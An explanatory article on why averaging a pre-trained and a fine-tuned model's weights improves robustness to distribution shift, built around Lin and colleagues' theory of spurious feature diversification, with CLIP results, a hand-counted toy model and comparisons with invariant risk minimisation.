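# Spurious feature diversification as an explanation of why averaged weights are robust

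## Why averaging two models' weights needs explaining

Weight averaging combines two neural networks into one by taking the mean of each pair of corresponding weights, the numbers a network learns in training. If one network is a large pre-trained image classifier and the other is the same classifier after further training on a particular task, the averaged network often handles unfamiliar kinds of images better than either of them. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, proposes that this happens because the averaged network uses a larger number of unreliable cues than either original network and relies less on each, so a single misleading cue rarely determines its answer.

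### Fine-tuning, shifted data and features

An image classifier gives every class a score, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest one. Much of this research uses CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, that each produce vectors. OpenAI trained it on captioned pictures from the web to raise the inner product between each picture's vector and its own caption's vector, relative to mismatched pairs. To use CLIP as a classifier, a user writes a caption for each class ("a photo of a lemon") and takes the inner product of the picture and caption vectors as that class's logit. CLIP used this way is called a zero-shot model because it has had no training on the task's own examples.

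Fine-tuning supplies that training and may change every parameter or only the last layer. The fine-tuned model is usually better than the original zero-shot model on test images from the same source as the fine-tuning examples, but it is often worse on shifted data, meaning test data from a different distribution (for example, paintings when the training images were photographs). The damage is also hard to notice from accuracy on ordinary test images. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned CLIP for ten epochs at two learning rates. The resulting models differed in accuracy by 0.3 percentage points on ordinary test images but by as much as 8 points on shifted data.

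The usual explanation concerns features, the properties of an input that a model can use. An invariant feature has the same relation to the label wherever the data come from. A spurious feature is correlated with the label in the training data but may not be elsewhere. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) cites models for detecting COVID-19 in chest radiographs that relied on where the data came from, not on the state of the lungs. Such a model can score well on radiographs from the sources it was trained on but poorly on those from a new source.

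### The gain from averaging

Wortsman and colleagues named their method WiSE-FT, for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning. Write θ₀ for the parameters of the zero-shot model, θ₁ for those of the fine-tuned model and α for a mixing coefficient between 0 and 1. The new model has the parameters

(1 − α)·θ₀ + α·θ₁.

An older technique, output averaging, runs both models on the input x and mixes their logits, giving (1 − α)·f(x, θ₀) + α·f(x, θ₁). Lin and colleagues call this an "output space ensemble" and call weight averaging a "weight space ensemble". The two methods give the same result if fine-tuning changed only the last, linear layer. If it changed every layer, the results differ because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. Weight averaging also takes less compute to run, since it evaluates one network instead of two.

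The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, that Wortsman and colleagues measured for the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP. They fine-tuned all its layers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then averaged the fine-tuned weights with the original ones (α = 0.5).

| Test set | Contents | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | WiSE-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | photographs like those used for fine-tuning | 68.3 | 81.3 | 81.7 |
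| ImageNet-V2 | a new reproduction of the ImageNet test set | 61.9 | 70.9 | 72.8 |
| ImageNet-R | renditions, such as paintings and sculptures, of 200 ImageNet classes | 77.6 | 65.6 | 78.7 |
| ImageNet Sketch | sketches instead of natural images | 48.2 | 46.3 | 53.9 |
| ObjectNet | objects in various scenes, with 113 classes that overlap with ImageNet's | 53.0 | 49.6 | 57.3 |
| ImageNet-A | natural images from 200 ImageNet classes that a standard network, ResNet-50, got wrong | 49.8 | 36.7 | 52.2 |
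| Mean of the five shifted sets | | 58.1 | 53.8 | 63.0 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 13 points on ImageNet but lowered it by 4.3 points across the shifted sets. It helped on only one shifted set, ImageNet-V2, which is the closest to the original. Averaging the two models' weights equally gave higher accuracy than the better of the two in every row. Choosing one of the two models at random for each picture would give about 56% on the shifted sets and 74.8% on ImageNet, while the averaged model reached 63.0% and 81.7%.

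The effect also doesn't depend on a lucky choice of model or coefficient. For a larger CLIP model, average accuracy on the shifted sets was 73.4% zero-shot, 68.6% after fine-tuning and 76.9% for the even mix. For ViT-B/16, the best coefficient was 0.40, which gave 63.5%, barely more than the even mix. On six further shifts, including satellite images and wildlife photographs from new places, the even mix beat the fine-tuned model by 1.7 to 23.2 points and lost at most 0.3 points on the original distribution.

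It is a little strange that averaging two networks' weights works at all. If the networks start from separate random parameters, the average does no better than guessing. Wortsman and colleagues point to earlier findings that models which share a starting point, such as a pre-trained model and its fine-tuned descendant, tend to be connected by a straight path in parameter space along which error stays low. This explains why the average isn't useless, but not why it should beat both models on data that neither saw.

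### How people use WiSE-FT now

These results date from 2021 and 2022, but the method has stayed in use longer than the models it was first applied to. In *Model soups need only one ingredient*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026) test on the same five shifted sets, where they both compare WiSE-FT with their own method and apply it on top of that method. They criticize WiSE-FT for using one mixing ratio for every layer. *AlphaWiSE* (2026) instead fits a separate ratio for each weight tensor. *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* (2026) describes a product application, a fashion-search model whose final weights come from a WiSE-FT mix.

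Weight averaging has also been used beyond image classification. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, average an early and a late checkpoint of the same fine-tuning run. Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, fine-tuned a general-purpose robot controller on 50 to 100 demonstrations of a chore such as wiping a whiteboard, then averaged it with the original. In scenes unlike the demonstrations, controllers fine-tuned by other methods succeeded 30 to 50% of the time on average. The merged controllers succeeded more than 60% of the time on one chore and close to 80% on the other. Yadav and colleagues write that they do not fully understand why merging works.

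Averaging two models' weights does not always work. *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026) reports a sweep of mixing coefficients for a fine-tuned speech recogniser, in which the word error rate on the main held-out set rose steadily as the mix moved towards the original model. On a second set of Turkish recordings, the mix had an error rate of 8.71%, between the 7.95% and 9.18% of the two models it combined. By contrast, *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, for a model fine-tuned on bird photographs, an even mix raised one held-out score from 71.6 to 82.3 while the score on the target birds held steady (91.1 before, 91.5 after). An explanation of weight averaging should let us predict when to expect each outcome.

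### Explanations already on offer

Wortsman and colleagues offered a partial explanation. For the simpler case where fine-tuning changes only the last layer, they measured each model's margin, the gap between its highest and second-highest logit. The fine-tuned model had the larger margin on ImageNet, and the zero-shot model had the larger margin under distribution shift. So when the two models disagree, the averaged model tends to match the one better suited to the data. This explanation is plausible, but it only covers cases where one of the two models is right.

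Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, attribute the robustness of averaged weights to lower variance, since averaging cancels part of the variation between training runs. Lin and colleagues object that this explanation covers only one component of the error and does not distinguish weight averaging from output averaging. Cha and colleagues (2021) attribute the robustness to flatter minima, regions of parameter space where small changes to the weights barely alter the loss. Lin and colleagues, following Ramé and colleagues, reply that the error bound behind this argument does not control the effect of the distribution shift and that flatness fails to explain many experimental results.

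### The view that spurious features must go

The success of averaging seems even stranger given a well-known theory of robustness. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) describe a classifier trained on pictures that mostly show cows on green pasture and camels in deserts. It learns to label green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, and fails on a cow at the beach. If the pictures come from two countries, with cows on grass 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other, the link between cows and grass is strong but varies. Arjovsky and colleagues conclude that a model should discard the link because it varies.

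Invariant risk minimisation looks for a representation of the data for which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. The method depends on variation between environments, because that variation exposes spurious features.

Arjovsky and colleagues discard such features altogether, rather than merely trusting them less, because they judge a predictor by its error in the worst environment that could arise. In their example, X₁ causes Y, with noise of variance σ², and Y in turn causes X₂, with noise of variance 1. A least-squares fit to both puts a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1) on X₂, which is 0.91 when σ² is 10 and 0.95 when it is 20. X₂ is therefore an excellent predictor in training. But another environment could set X₂ to a million regardless of Y, and then any weight on it, however small, would produce an enormous error, so only a predictor that ignores X₂ has a finite worst-case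 error.

By that standard, weight averaging should not work. Ordinary training minimises error on the pooled examples and does not stop a model from using spurious features, so an average of two such models can inherit the unreliable cues of both. An adversary who chose the test data could make all of those cues fail at once. Yet the averaged CLIP gained 4.9 points over the better of its two original models on the shifted sets, while invariant risk minimisation has had disappointing results on real data. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* noted in 2020 that ordinary training seemed to remain the best available method on many such problems. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) questions whether the method finds invariant predictors at all. Lin and colleagues list further obstacles, including the large number of environments it needs and the difficulty of optimising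 it in deep networks. Research on the method continues, and *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) applies it to text classifiers, with training sets built so that the strength of the spurious cues varies.

Lin and colleagues ask how likely a model is to fail when cues break by chance, instead of when an adversary turns every cue against it at once. Test sets like ObjectNet involve no such adversary. By this measure, a model with many spurious features can be safer than one with few.

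### A brown dog on the grass

The paper's illustration has three classes: dogs, cows and camels. The animal's shape is an invariant feature, while background and fur are spurious features. In the training pictures, dogs are black and stand on a floor, cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and camels are brown and stand on sand. One model has learned shape and background, another has learned shape and fur, and both classify every training picture correctly.

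The test picture shows a brown dog on grass. The logits are in the order dog, cow, camel. The model that uses backgrounds outputs (0.4, 0.6, 0) and predicts "cow". The model that uses fur outputs (0.4, 0, 0.6) and predicts "camel". Averaging their logits gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), so the prediction is "dog".

Neither parent was right, so this is not a case of the better-informed model winning the argument. Both models drew the same 0.4 from the dog's shape, and the mean preserves it. The grass misled only one of them and the fur only the other, so averaging cuts each false signal in half. Lin and colleagues call such cases FalseFalseTrue, and they went on to find them in the ImageNet test sets. (The arithmetic here is that of output averaging, which they treat as similar to weight averaging for the purpose of the illustration.)

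The example depends on three conditions. It needs at least three classes, because with only two, two wrong models always favour the same wrong answer, and so does their mean. It also needs logits of similar size. If the fur model's were more than twice as large as they are, "camel" would win the average. Lin and colleagues' later method, balanced averaging, aims to prevent this kind of imbalance. Most importantly, the two cues must favour different wrong classes. If the dog had dotted fur, both models would give (0.4, 0.6, 0), and averaging them would change nothing. How much averaging helps therefore depends on how often broken cues favour the same wrong class, which is a counting problem when there are more than two cues.

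## A toy model with several spurious features, counted by hand

Lin and colleagues turn the example of the brown dog on the grass into a probability model simple enough to work out by hand how often a classifier fails under shift. The model keeps the three classes but allows any number of invariant and spurious features. Earlier theory on invariant learning used similar models. Lin and colleagues add the combination of three classes and several spurious features, so that spurious features that fail under shift can favour different wrong classes.

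### How the model generates pictures

Each picture belongs to one of the three classes with equal probability. Every feature has three versions, one for each class. For the background, these are floor (dog), grass (cow) and sand (camel). The model represents each version by a vector, written μⱼ(k) for feature j and class k. A picture contains one version of each feature, plus noise:

xⱼ = μⱼ(cⱼ) + noise.

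Here cⱼ is the class that feature j points to, and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in every direction. For example, if a dog stands on grass, its background points to "cow".

An invariant feature always points to the true class. A spurious feature also does so throughout training, but under shift it has probability p, the break probability, of pointing to a class picked uniformly at random from the three. Otherwise it still points to the true class. The random pick is the true class a third of the time, so under shift a spurious feature points to the true class with probability 1 − 2p/3 and to each wrong class with probability p/3. At p = 0 there is no shift, and at p = 1 the spurious features carry no information about the label.

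The model makes this random choice once for each class in a test distribution, not separately for each picture. If grass replaces the floor for dogs, every dog in that test set stands on grass. A classifier therefore gets nearly all the dogs in a given test set right, or nearly none, or about half. The accuracies below are averages over all the test sets that the shift could produce. (A separate draw for each picture would give the same averages, but individual test sets would differ less.)

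### What counts as a classifier

A classifier in this model has two parts. The first is a mask of zeros and ones that selects some of the features and adds up their vectors. The second is a linear classifier, which computes the logit for each class as the inner product of that sum with the class's weight vector. Lin and colleagues intend this as a much simplified vision transformer, with the mask in place of the encoder. A vision transformer is a network that cuts a picture into patches, encodes each patch as a vector and classifies the result.

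Training sets only the linear part. The theory takes the mask as given: it assumes that each network picks up some of the available features, and doesn't explain which ones. The linear part minimises the usual classification loss (cross-entropy) on an unlimited supply of training examples. The best weight vector for a class is then, up to a scale factor, the mean of the summed features in that class:

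w(k) = sum of μⱼ(k) over the selected features.

Spurious features get the same weight as invariant ones because both always point to the true class in training, so the training data provides no way to distinguish them.

Unlimited data also rules out lower variance as the explanation here. No classifier has fitted the noise in a limited sample, and every one is almost perfect on the training distribution. Any gain from averaging must come from the shift. This roughly fits the CLIP results, where averaging helped much more on the shifted sets than on ImageNet.

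### Two assumptions that turn logits into counts

The orthogonality assumption is that every vector μⱼ(k) has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others. With ten features there are 30 such vectors, so the space needs at least 30 dimensions, which is not many by the standards of modern networks. The inner product of two of these vectors is 1 if they are the same feature in the same version and 0 otherwise. This makes the logits very simple:

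logit of class k = number of selected features that point to k, plus noise.

Grass adds 1 to the logit for "cow", adds nothing to the other two logits, and doesn't interfere with the fur's contribution. This strong assumption makes counting possible. In a real network, some features would carry more weight than others, and the vectors for grass and dotted fur might well overlap, since both go with cows.

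The small-noise assumption is that σ is small enough, given the number of features, that noise almost never overturns a lead of one. Lin and colleagues use σ = 0.01 in their simulation. For a classifier with five features, the noise in the gap between two logits then has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so a lead of one is about 14 standard deviations. Noise matters only when two classes tie, and it is equally likely to favour either class, so the classifier gets about half of those pictures right. We can therefore count features in whole numbers and treat a tie as half an error.

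### One model against the average

The paper's first worked example has four invariant features and six spurious ones. One model uses two of the invariant features and three of the spurious ones, and the other model uses the rest, so they have no feature in common. Suppose the picture shows a dog. (The other two classes work the same way.)

For either model, "dog" starts with a logit of 2 from the invariant features, and the three spurious features can each add 1 to any class. "Cow" wins outright only if all three point to it. If two point to "cow" and the third to "camel", "dog" and "cow" tie at 2. If the third points to "dog" instead, "dog" wins by 3 to 2.

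Averaging the two models' outputs adds their counts and halves the sums. Halving does not change which class wins, so we can use the sums directly. "Dog" now starts with a count of 4, and there are six spurious features. Averaging the weights gives the same predictions here, but only because the two models share no features.

The table lists every case in which "cow" beats or ties "dog".

| Classifier | Spurious features point to | Logits for dog, cow, camel | Result | Probability |
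|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 3 cow | 2, 3, 0 | wrong | p³/27 |
| One model | 2 cow, 1 camel | 2, 2, 1 | tie | 3p³/27 |
| Average | 6 cow | 4, 6, 0 | wrong | p⁶/729 |
| Average | 5 cow, 1 camel | 4, 5, 1 | wrong | 6p⁶/729 |
| Average | 5 cow, 1 dog | 5, 5, 0 | tie | 6(p/3)⁵(1 − 2p/3) |
| Average | 4 cow, 2 camel | 4, 4, 2 | tie | 15p⁶/729 |

The whole-number factors count the ways of choosing which features go where. For example, there are six ways to choose the one feature out of six that points to "camel", and 15 ways to choose two features out of six. Each row also has a mirror image in which "camel" takes the place of "cow". The two can never happen together, because there are too few spurious features to bring both wrong classes level with "dog", so we double every probability.

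For one model, the error rate is 2 × (p³/27 + ½ × 3p³/27) = 5p³/27, which gives

accuracy of one model = 1 − 5p³/27.

For the average, the two outright failures add up to 7p⁶/729. The two ties add up to 18p⁵/729 + 3p⁶/729, and half of that counts as error. Doubling the total for the mirror images gives

accuracy of the average = 1 − 2p⁵/81 − 17p⁶/729.

At p = 0.9, one model has an accuracy of 0.865 and the average has an accuracy of 0.973, so averaging removes four-fifths of the errors. Lin and colleagues checked these values with 1,000 simulated runs, each with 20,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples. The mean accuracy was 0.866 for each model alone and 0.974 for the average, whether they averaged outputs or weights.

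Averaging reduces the error rate by a larger factor when the shift is milder. At p = 0.5, a single model is wrong 2.3% of the time and the average 0.11%, a twentyfold difference. At p = 1, the error rates are 18.5% and 4.8%, a little under a fourfold difference. A single model fails only if three features break, while the average fails only if at least five do. Two additional breaks are much less likely when each break is rare.

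Averaging leaves the share of invariant features at two-fifths. The adversary in the invariant-learning literature could still defeat the average by pointing all six spurious features to "cow", because they outnumber the four invariant features. But this is much less likely to happen by chance than with a single model. At p = 0.9, the probability that every spurious feature in use points to "cow" is 2.7% for one model and 0.07% for the average.

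### Where the gain comes from

The worked example contains FalseFalseTrue cases like the brown dog on the grass. If all three of one model's spurious features point to "cow" and all three of the other's point to "camel", the summed logits are 4 for "dog", 3 for "cow" and 3 for "camel", so the combined prediction is "dog".

But these cases contribute only a small part of the gain. At p = 0.9 each model is wrong 13.5% of the time, and they fail independently, so both are wrong 1.8% of the time (0.135 × 0.135). Even if the average corrected every one of those errors, that would account for only 1.8 of the 10.8 points it gains over a single model. The rest must come from pictures that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

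The average does well on those pictures because a model in this example can only be wrong by a narrow margin. Its worst logits are 2, 3, 0, a deficit of one. A model that is right can lead by as much as 5, which happens when none of its spurious features point to a wrong class. If one model is wrong outright and the other is right outright, the average is also right, unless the second model's logits are 3, 2, 0 and its lead cancels the first model's deficit, which leaves a tie. Wortsman and colleagues made a similar argument about margins for CLIP. The toy model adds that the margins differ because the invariant features always support the true class and so limit how far a model can go wrong.

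Averaging also helps with only two classes. If we remove "camel" and let a broken feature choose between "dog" and "cow" at random, accuracy at p = 0.9 still rises from 0.909 for one model to 0.961 for the average. The most surprising cases, FalseFalseTrue, are impossible here because they require a third class.

The example relies on the models having equal numbers of features and logits on the same scale. Lin and colleagues derive a general formula for other numbers of features and show that the gain shrinks if one model's logits are much larger than the other's.

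### A wrong formula in the main text

Proposition 1 in the paper's main text gives the single model an accuracy of 1 − p³/9, whereas the count above gives 1 − 5p³/27. The version Lin and colleagues published at ICLR also has 1 − p³/9, so it was not just a slip in an early draft.

The full proof of Proposition 1, in the paper's appendix, goes through the same failures and ties and also arrives at 1 − 5p³/27. At p = 0.9 this formula gives 0.865, which the table of simulation results lists as the theoretical value, and the simulated accuracy was 0.866. The formula printed in the main text would give 0.919. The formula for the average is the same in the main text and the appendix.

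Ties contribute exactly p³/9 to the error rate, and outright failures contribute another 2p³/27. Leaving out the outright failures would produce the printed formula. That may be how the mistake arose, though the paper gives no indication either way.

The conclusion still holds, because Lin and colleagues claim only that the gain exceeds p³/81, which is true with either formula. The mistake makes averaging look less useful than it is. At p = 0.9, the printed formula gives a gain of 5.4 points, half the correct figure of 10.8. The correct single-model formula is in the appendix.

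### When the cues break together

Multiplying p/3 by itself three times to get p³/27 is valid only if the three features break independently. Lin and colleagues do not list independence among their numbered assumptions. It comes in at the point where they multiply the probabilities. (They do state it for the set of coloured digits that they later built to test the theory.)

Independence can fail. If a dog is photographed on a dairy farm, the grass, fence, barn and mud would all point to "cow" for the same reason, which is that they are all part of the farm.

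In the extreme case, a single cause controls all six spurious features. With probability p, the cause picks a class at random, and every spurious feature points to that class. Each feature still points to "cow" with probability p/3, but now they all do so together. When they do, a single model has 3 for "cow" against 2 for "dog", and the average has 6 against 4. The two fail on the same pictures, so averaging doesn't improve accuracy. Both have an accuracy of 1 − 2p/3, which is 0.40 at p = 0.9.

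The single model's accuracy has also fallen, from 0.865 to 0.40, although no individual feature has become less reliable. A model's accuracy therefore depends on more than the break probability.

Other cases fall between these extremes. The table compares four arrangements at p = 0.9. In all four, the two models still share no features, and each spurious feature still points to each wrong class 30% of the time.

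| How the spurious features break | One model | Average | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six independently | 0.865 | 0.973 | 10.8 |
| Each model's three together, independently of the other model's | 0.400 | 0.820 | 42.0 |
| In pairs, with one feature from each model | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0 |
| All six together | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0 |

The second row is perhaps the most surprising, because averaging helps more here than when all the features are independent. One cause controls the first model's spurious features and a separate cause controls the second model's, so each model is fragile, but in unrelated ways. The average fails only if both causes point to the same wrong class, which has probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.18. If they point to different wrong classes, the logits are 4, 3 and 3, and the average is right.

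In the third row, each of the first model's spurious features has a partner in the second model, and the two always point to the same class. The first model might use grass and the second a fence, with the two always appearing together. The second model's counts are then identical to the first's, so adding them doubles every logit and does not change the predicted class.

Averaging can still help when the features within one model depend on each other. Dependence between the two models' features removes the gain, and it can occur even when the models have different features.

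Ramé and colleagues reach a similar condition by analyzing the variation between training runs. Averaging M models divides the variance of their predictions by M but adds a covariance term, which measures how far the models vary together. If they vary identically, this term cancels the entire reduction in variance. The third and fourth rows of the table show the equivalent effect when the randomness comes from the shift rather than from training.

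Real cases probably mix shared and independent failures. Suppose a single cause controls all the spurious features in one test set out of ten, and they break independently in the other nine. At p = 0.9, one model then has an accuracy of 0.819 and the average has 0.916, a gain of 9.7 points, which is not much less than before. But about 70% of the average's remaining errors now come from the shared cause. Adding more models with more features of the same kind would not reduce those errors, so the average would still be wrong at least 6% of the time.

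## What the general formula does and does not say about spurious features

Counting cases by hand works for three or six spurious features, but with twenty there are too many combinations to list. Lin and colleagues therefore derive a general formula, Proposition 2, which gives the approximate accuracy for any number of features. They conclude in their abstract that "incorporating a large number of diverse spurious features weakens their individual contributions" and so improves accuracy under shift. The formula supports that conclusion only if the individual contributions do get weaker, and adding spurious features does not always weaken them.

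### From a count to a formula

Suppose again that the picture shows a dog, and consider the lead of "dog" over "cow", meaning the difference between their logits. Each invariant feature adds 1 to this lead. A spurious feature adds 1 if it points to "dog" (probability 1 − 2p/3), subtracts 1 if it points to "cow" (probability p/3) and adds nothing if it points to "camel" (also p/3). On average it adds

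(1 − 2p/3) − p/3 = 1 − p.

The square of its contribution is 1 unless it points to "camel", so the mean square is 1 − p/3 and the variance is

1 − p/3 − (1 − p)² = p(5 − 3p)/3.

Now take a model with n_v invariant and n_s spurious features. The means add up and, because the features break independently, so do the variances. The lead has mean (1 − p)n_s + n_v and variance n_s · p(5 − 3p)/3. Dividing the lead by √n_s takes n_s out of the variance and leaves a mean of

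t = ((1 − p)n_s + n_v)/√n_s.

This number compares the expected lead with the size of its random variation. The lead over "camel" must also be positive. The two leads tend to rise together because a feature that points to "dog" raises both. Each spurious feature contributes p(4 − 3p)/3 to their covariance. F_p(t) is the probability that both leads are positive if we treat them as normally distributed. It increases with t, so at a given p the model with the higher t has the higher predicted accuracy.

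The formula uses a normal approximation, which suits sums of many features. At p = 0.9, it gives 0.906 for the earlier model with two invariant and three spurious features, while the exact figure is 0.865. For the average of two such models, it gives 0.978, and the exact figure is 0.973. For a model with five invariant and 20 spurious features, it gives 0.948, compared with 0.942 from an exact count and 0.940 from Lin and colleagues' simulation. The formula's results are slightly too high in all three cases, but they rank the models correctly.

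The formula also extends to K classes. The mean contribution stays at 1 − p, but the variance becomes p(K + 2 − pK)/K. At p = 0.9 that is 0.69 for three classes and 0.27 for ten, because broken features are spread over more wrong classes and seldom point to the same one. With more classes, there are also more wrong ones that could outscore the correct one, but this effect is smaller than that of the lower variance. For the model with five invariant and 20 spurious features, the predicted error rate falls from about 5% with three classes to at most 1.2% with ten.

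### Averaging two models

When two models' outputs are averaged, we can again add the logits and ignore the halving. If the models have equal numbers of features and none in common, the expected lead is twice that of each model, but its standard deviation is only √2 times as large. The ratio of the expected lead to its standard deviation therefore rises from t to √2 · t.

If both models use the same spurious feature, its contribution counts twice, which multiplies its variance by four. Two separate features that each count once have only twice the variance of one. Let the second model have m_v invariant and m_s spurious features, and let both models use o of the same spurious features. The average then has

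t = ((1 − p)(n_s + m_s) + n_v + m_v)/√(n_s + m_s + 2o).

The formula does not include the number of invariant features the two models share. An invariant feature always points to the true class, so it adds nothing to the variance, whether the models use the same invariant features or different ones.

In their second example, Lin and colleagues fix p at 0.9 and give the first model five invariant and 20 spurious features, so t = 7/√20 = 1.57. They then vary the second model, which shares no features with the first. If it also has five invariant and 20 spurious features, the average has t = 14/√40 = 2.21, and predicted accuracy rises from 0.948 to 0.993.

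If the second model has 20 spurious features and no invariant ones, the average has t = 9/√40 = 1.42. Predicted accuracy falls to 0.925, below that of the first model alone, even though the number of different spurious features has doubled from 20 to 40.

This exception is narrow. The second model is very poor by itself, with a predicted accuracy of 0.57, and a single invariant feature would raise the average to 1.58. Lin and colleagues report gains for most of the combinations they tried and mention that averaging with a much weaker model can do harm. In their appendix, however, they give an unconditional inequality in which the average's t is never lower than either model's, and this pair of models violates it.

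### When another spurious feature helps

The same formula shows what happens when one model picks up more spurious features while its invariant features stay the same. Written as

t = (1 − p)√n_s + n_v/√n_s,

it has one term that grows with n_s and one that shrinks. The first reflects the information that spurious features still carry under shift, and the second reflects the steadying effect of the invariant features, which weakens as the number of spurious features grows. An additional spurious feature raises t only once n_s exceeds n_v/(1 − p).

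With five invariant features and p = 0.9, that threshold is 50. Increasing the number of spurious features from 20 to 50 lowers t from 1.57 to 1.41, and t does not return to 1.57 until there are 125. At p = 0.5, the threshold is only 10. At p = 1, there is no threshold because spurious features carry no information, so each new one only adds noise. If the model has no invariant features, every new spurious feature helps for any p below 1.

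In this theory, a model with five invariant features and four or fewer spurious ones never fails, because the spurious features cannot outweigh the invariant ones. The formula therefore gives no reason to include spurious features in a model that could do without them.

The strongest support for Lin and colleagues' view is the case of two models that share all their invariant features and none of their spurious ones. Averaging their outputs gives √2 · t, the same as for two models with no features in common. Averaging adds no invariant features here, so all of the gain comes from the variety of spurious ones. The gain disappears if the models share their spurious features too.

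The table gives t for two models with five invariant and 20 spurious features each, at p = 0.9. The last column shows an alternative to averaging, training a single new linear classifier on all the distinct features of both models.

| What the two models share | Averaging outputs | Retraining on the merged features |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| All invariant features | 2.21 | 1.42 |
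| All spurious features | 1.57 | 2.68 |
| Everything | 1.57 | 1.57 |

In the second row, averaging does much better than the single model and retraining does worse, although both use the same five invariant and 40 spurious features. They differ in how they weight those features. Averaging keeps the invariant features at full weight, because both models use them, and halves the weight of each spurious feature, because only one model uses it. Retraining gives all 45 features equal weight, because nothing in the training data favors any of them.

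We can put this into the formula by giving each spurious feature a weight w, relative to a weight of 1 for each invariant feature:

t = (1 − p)√n_s + n_v/(w√n_s).

For a fixed set of features, a smaller weight w on each spurious feature always gives a higher t. If the total spurious weight w · n_s is fixed instead, t grows in proportion to √n_s, so it always helps to spread that weight over more features, as averaging does. Adding features at full weight can lower t because it raises the total.

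As w approaches zero, t grows without limit, so the ideal model uses no spurious features, as Arjovsky and colleagues recommended. In practice it is hard to find out which features are spurious, but averaging doesn't require this knowledge. It reduces the weight of whatever features the models do not share, which is useful if they share more of their invariant features than of their spurious ones.

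A model may need spurious features to predict well when its invariant features are weak. The toy model leaves out this reason to keep them, because its invariant features are almost free of noise and are sufficient by themselves. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) studies linear regression on inputs made up of a core feature and a spurious one, such as a boat and its background. It measures reliance on the background by replacing the boat with an unrelated one and checking whether the output still varies with the original label. The paper proves a trade-off between this reliance and the test loss, which implies that some reliance can improve predictions on data like the training set.

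### Random shifts and the worst shift

The accuracies above are averages over random shifts. Lin and colleagues adapted their set-up from Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020) and Wald and colleagues (2022), who, like Arjovsky and colleagues, instead judge a model by its performance under the worst possible shift.

By that standard, averaging does not help in the example with four invariant and six spurious features. Lin and colleagues prove that the average's worst-case accuracy exceeds that of the better single model by at most a negligible term. Against an adversary, accuracy depends on the spurious features' share of the total weight, which averaging does not reduce.

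Lin and colleagues consider the worst case too pessimistic to be informative here, because it depends only on whether some shift would make a model fail, not on how likely that shift is. That seems right for explaining why the average did better, since both original models and their average score near zero in the worst case. Of the five shifted sets, ImageNet-A is the closest to what an adversary would choose. Its pictures were selected because a network misclassified them, but that network was not one of the models tested here.

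The worst-case standard is more appropriate when someone needs a guarantee. Because the toy model's shifts affect a whole class at once, an expected accuracy of 0.948 means there is roughly a 5% chance that the classifier will misclassify nearly all the dogs in a given test set. A hospital that installs one classifier would get the accuracy of a single draw from that distribution rather than the average.

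The expected-accuracy standard also needs an assumption about which shifts are likely. In the toy model, a broken feature picks a class at random, so even at p = 1 a spurious feature is only useless, whereas a real shift could make it misleading. Suppose each spurious feature points to the true class 10% of the time and to each wrong class 45% of the time. It then subtracts 0.35 from the lead on average, and a model with five invariant and 20 spurious features has t = −0.45. Averaging it with a model that has the same number of each type of feature, but none in common, still multiplies t by √2, which now lowers it to −0.63. Averaging makes the more likely outcome more certain, so it helps only if the expected lead is positive.

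Shifts that penalise what training rewards occur in practice. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) finds that, on several datasets, models with higher accuracy on ordinary test data can have lower accuracy on shifted data. It also argues that earlier studies could have missed this pattern because of the models they selected. These results aren't direct evidence that spurious features reversed their meaning.

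Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, propose a standard between average and worst-case performance. They argue that a model with good average performance can still do badly on a large share of possible test distributions, while worst-case training guards against outcomes that are unlikely in practice. They also note that the worst-case problem cannot be solved without restricting how test distributions may differ. They instead choose a probability α and minimise the error rate that the model stays within on at least that fraction of test distributions. Setting α = 1 recovers the worst case, apart from shifts that have probability zero.

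This standard gives the following error rates for the worked example, in which each model has two invariant and three spurious features and p = 0.9. Each class can fail separately, so misclassifying every example of one class gives an error rate of one third.

| Fraction of test distributions covered (α) | One model | Average of two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
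| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average is better at every level except the last. So averaging helps even when we look beyond the mean, provided we ignore some very unlikely shifts. The benefit also depends on the independence assumption, because a shared cause behind all the spurious features would make those shifts common.

Eastwood and colleagues use the variation between training environments to estimate which shifts are probable. They also prove that, as α approaches 1, their method learns predictors with the same error in every environment, and that under further conditions it recovers the causal predictor that invariant learning aims for. On this view, how far to distrust spurious features depends on how cautious one wants to be. In *Generalizing to any diverse distribution*, Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues still consider the worst case, but only among test distributions that are sufficiently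 diverse. A test set in which every dog has the same cow-like background and fur might well be excluded.

### Later theory on diverse features

Other researchers have concluded that models should learn a wider range of features, but often for a different reason. Lin and colleagues note that earlier explanations either did not distinguish invariant from spurious features or held that diversity helps by adding invariant features that one model had missed. The two explanations support different methods. In the table of overlaps, averaging outputs helps when the models have different spurious features. If only their invariant features differ, averaging gives no gain and retraining on the merged set gives a large one.

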